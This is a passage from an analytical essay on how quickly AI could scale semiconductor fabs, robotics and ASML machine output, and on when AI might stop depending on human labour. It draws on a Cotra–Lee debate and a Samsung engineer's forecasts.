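In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about robots. Lee sees less than a 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use because the software controlling them is bad. Lee worries more about their bodies, and especially about repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying. He once wrote about pavement delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire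 a person for the rest. Those people would be scattered, because a mine in Chile, for example, would need someone on site.

Lee also asked whether people are the bottleneck at TSMC, and whether its fabs would run dramatically faster without them. Cotra answered that the gain would come mainly from building more fabs. This seems right, and it shifts the question from the fabs to the companies that build and equip them, which is where the Samsung engineer had placed it.

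Automation could change the world before AIs can do without people, so self-sufficiency is a poor test of its impact. Output could rise tenfold while people still had to do thousands of repairs. Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AIs need, and guesses that it is tens of millions today. That number could fall a long way before reaching zero.

### What a jump in thinking would do

The Samsung engineer's view and the industrial analysis are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both imply that AI would have a fairly small effect at first. A fab takes two to four years to build, so an AI that appeared tomorrow could hardly change how many new fabs open within the engineer's timeframe of two to three years. The industrial analysis also allows several years just to manufacture enough robots.

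A difference in growth rates has a much larger effect over ten years than over three. If ASML's output grew by 30 per cent a year from 65 machines, it would be about 143 after three years and about 900 after ten. At 60 per cent a year, it would be less than twice that after three years but about eight times that after ten. So the engineer's estimate could be right about 2028 and still be of little use for predicting 2036.

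They disagree about redesign. The engineer imagines humanoids in today's fabs, competing with machines that already work well. The industrial analysis describes new equipment with parts that slide onto locating pins, and faulty modules that a robot can pull out and send elsewhere for repair. Drexler goes further in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*. He calculates that a single-motion device that costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast would give 1,000 times the throughput for the money. This is a strong argument against filling factories with humanoids, but it applies less to repairs, where the next motion is often different from the last. The chipmakers' survey partly supports both sides, since it suggests that redesign is necessary but will be slow.

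New kinds of equipment are the hardest part to predict. The engineer would reconsider if an AI found a way to print tiny patterns without EUV, using machines that companies could build quickly. Nobody can rule that out, but the new machines would need their own factories, suppliers and yield ramp.

If AI crossed a threshold in thinking but not in physical work, wafer production would probably start to grow faster rather than jump. Outsiders would see orders for machines and new building sites years before most of the extra chips, which is more warning than people usually expect from a sudden advance in AI.

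AI could increase the amount of useful computing without more wafers. If it found every cause of failure, a fab with a yield of 70 per cent could sell up to 43 per cent more working chips from the same wafers. A better chip design gets more computing out of each wafer, but it has to wait for new masks and a production run. Better software doesn't have to wait for the fab. The engineer also makes this exception, allowing that AI could improve itself very quickly through better algorithms on existing chips.
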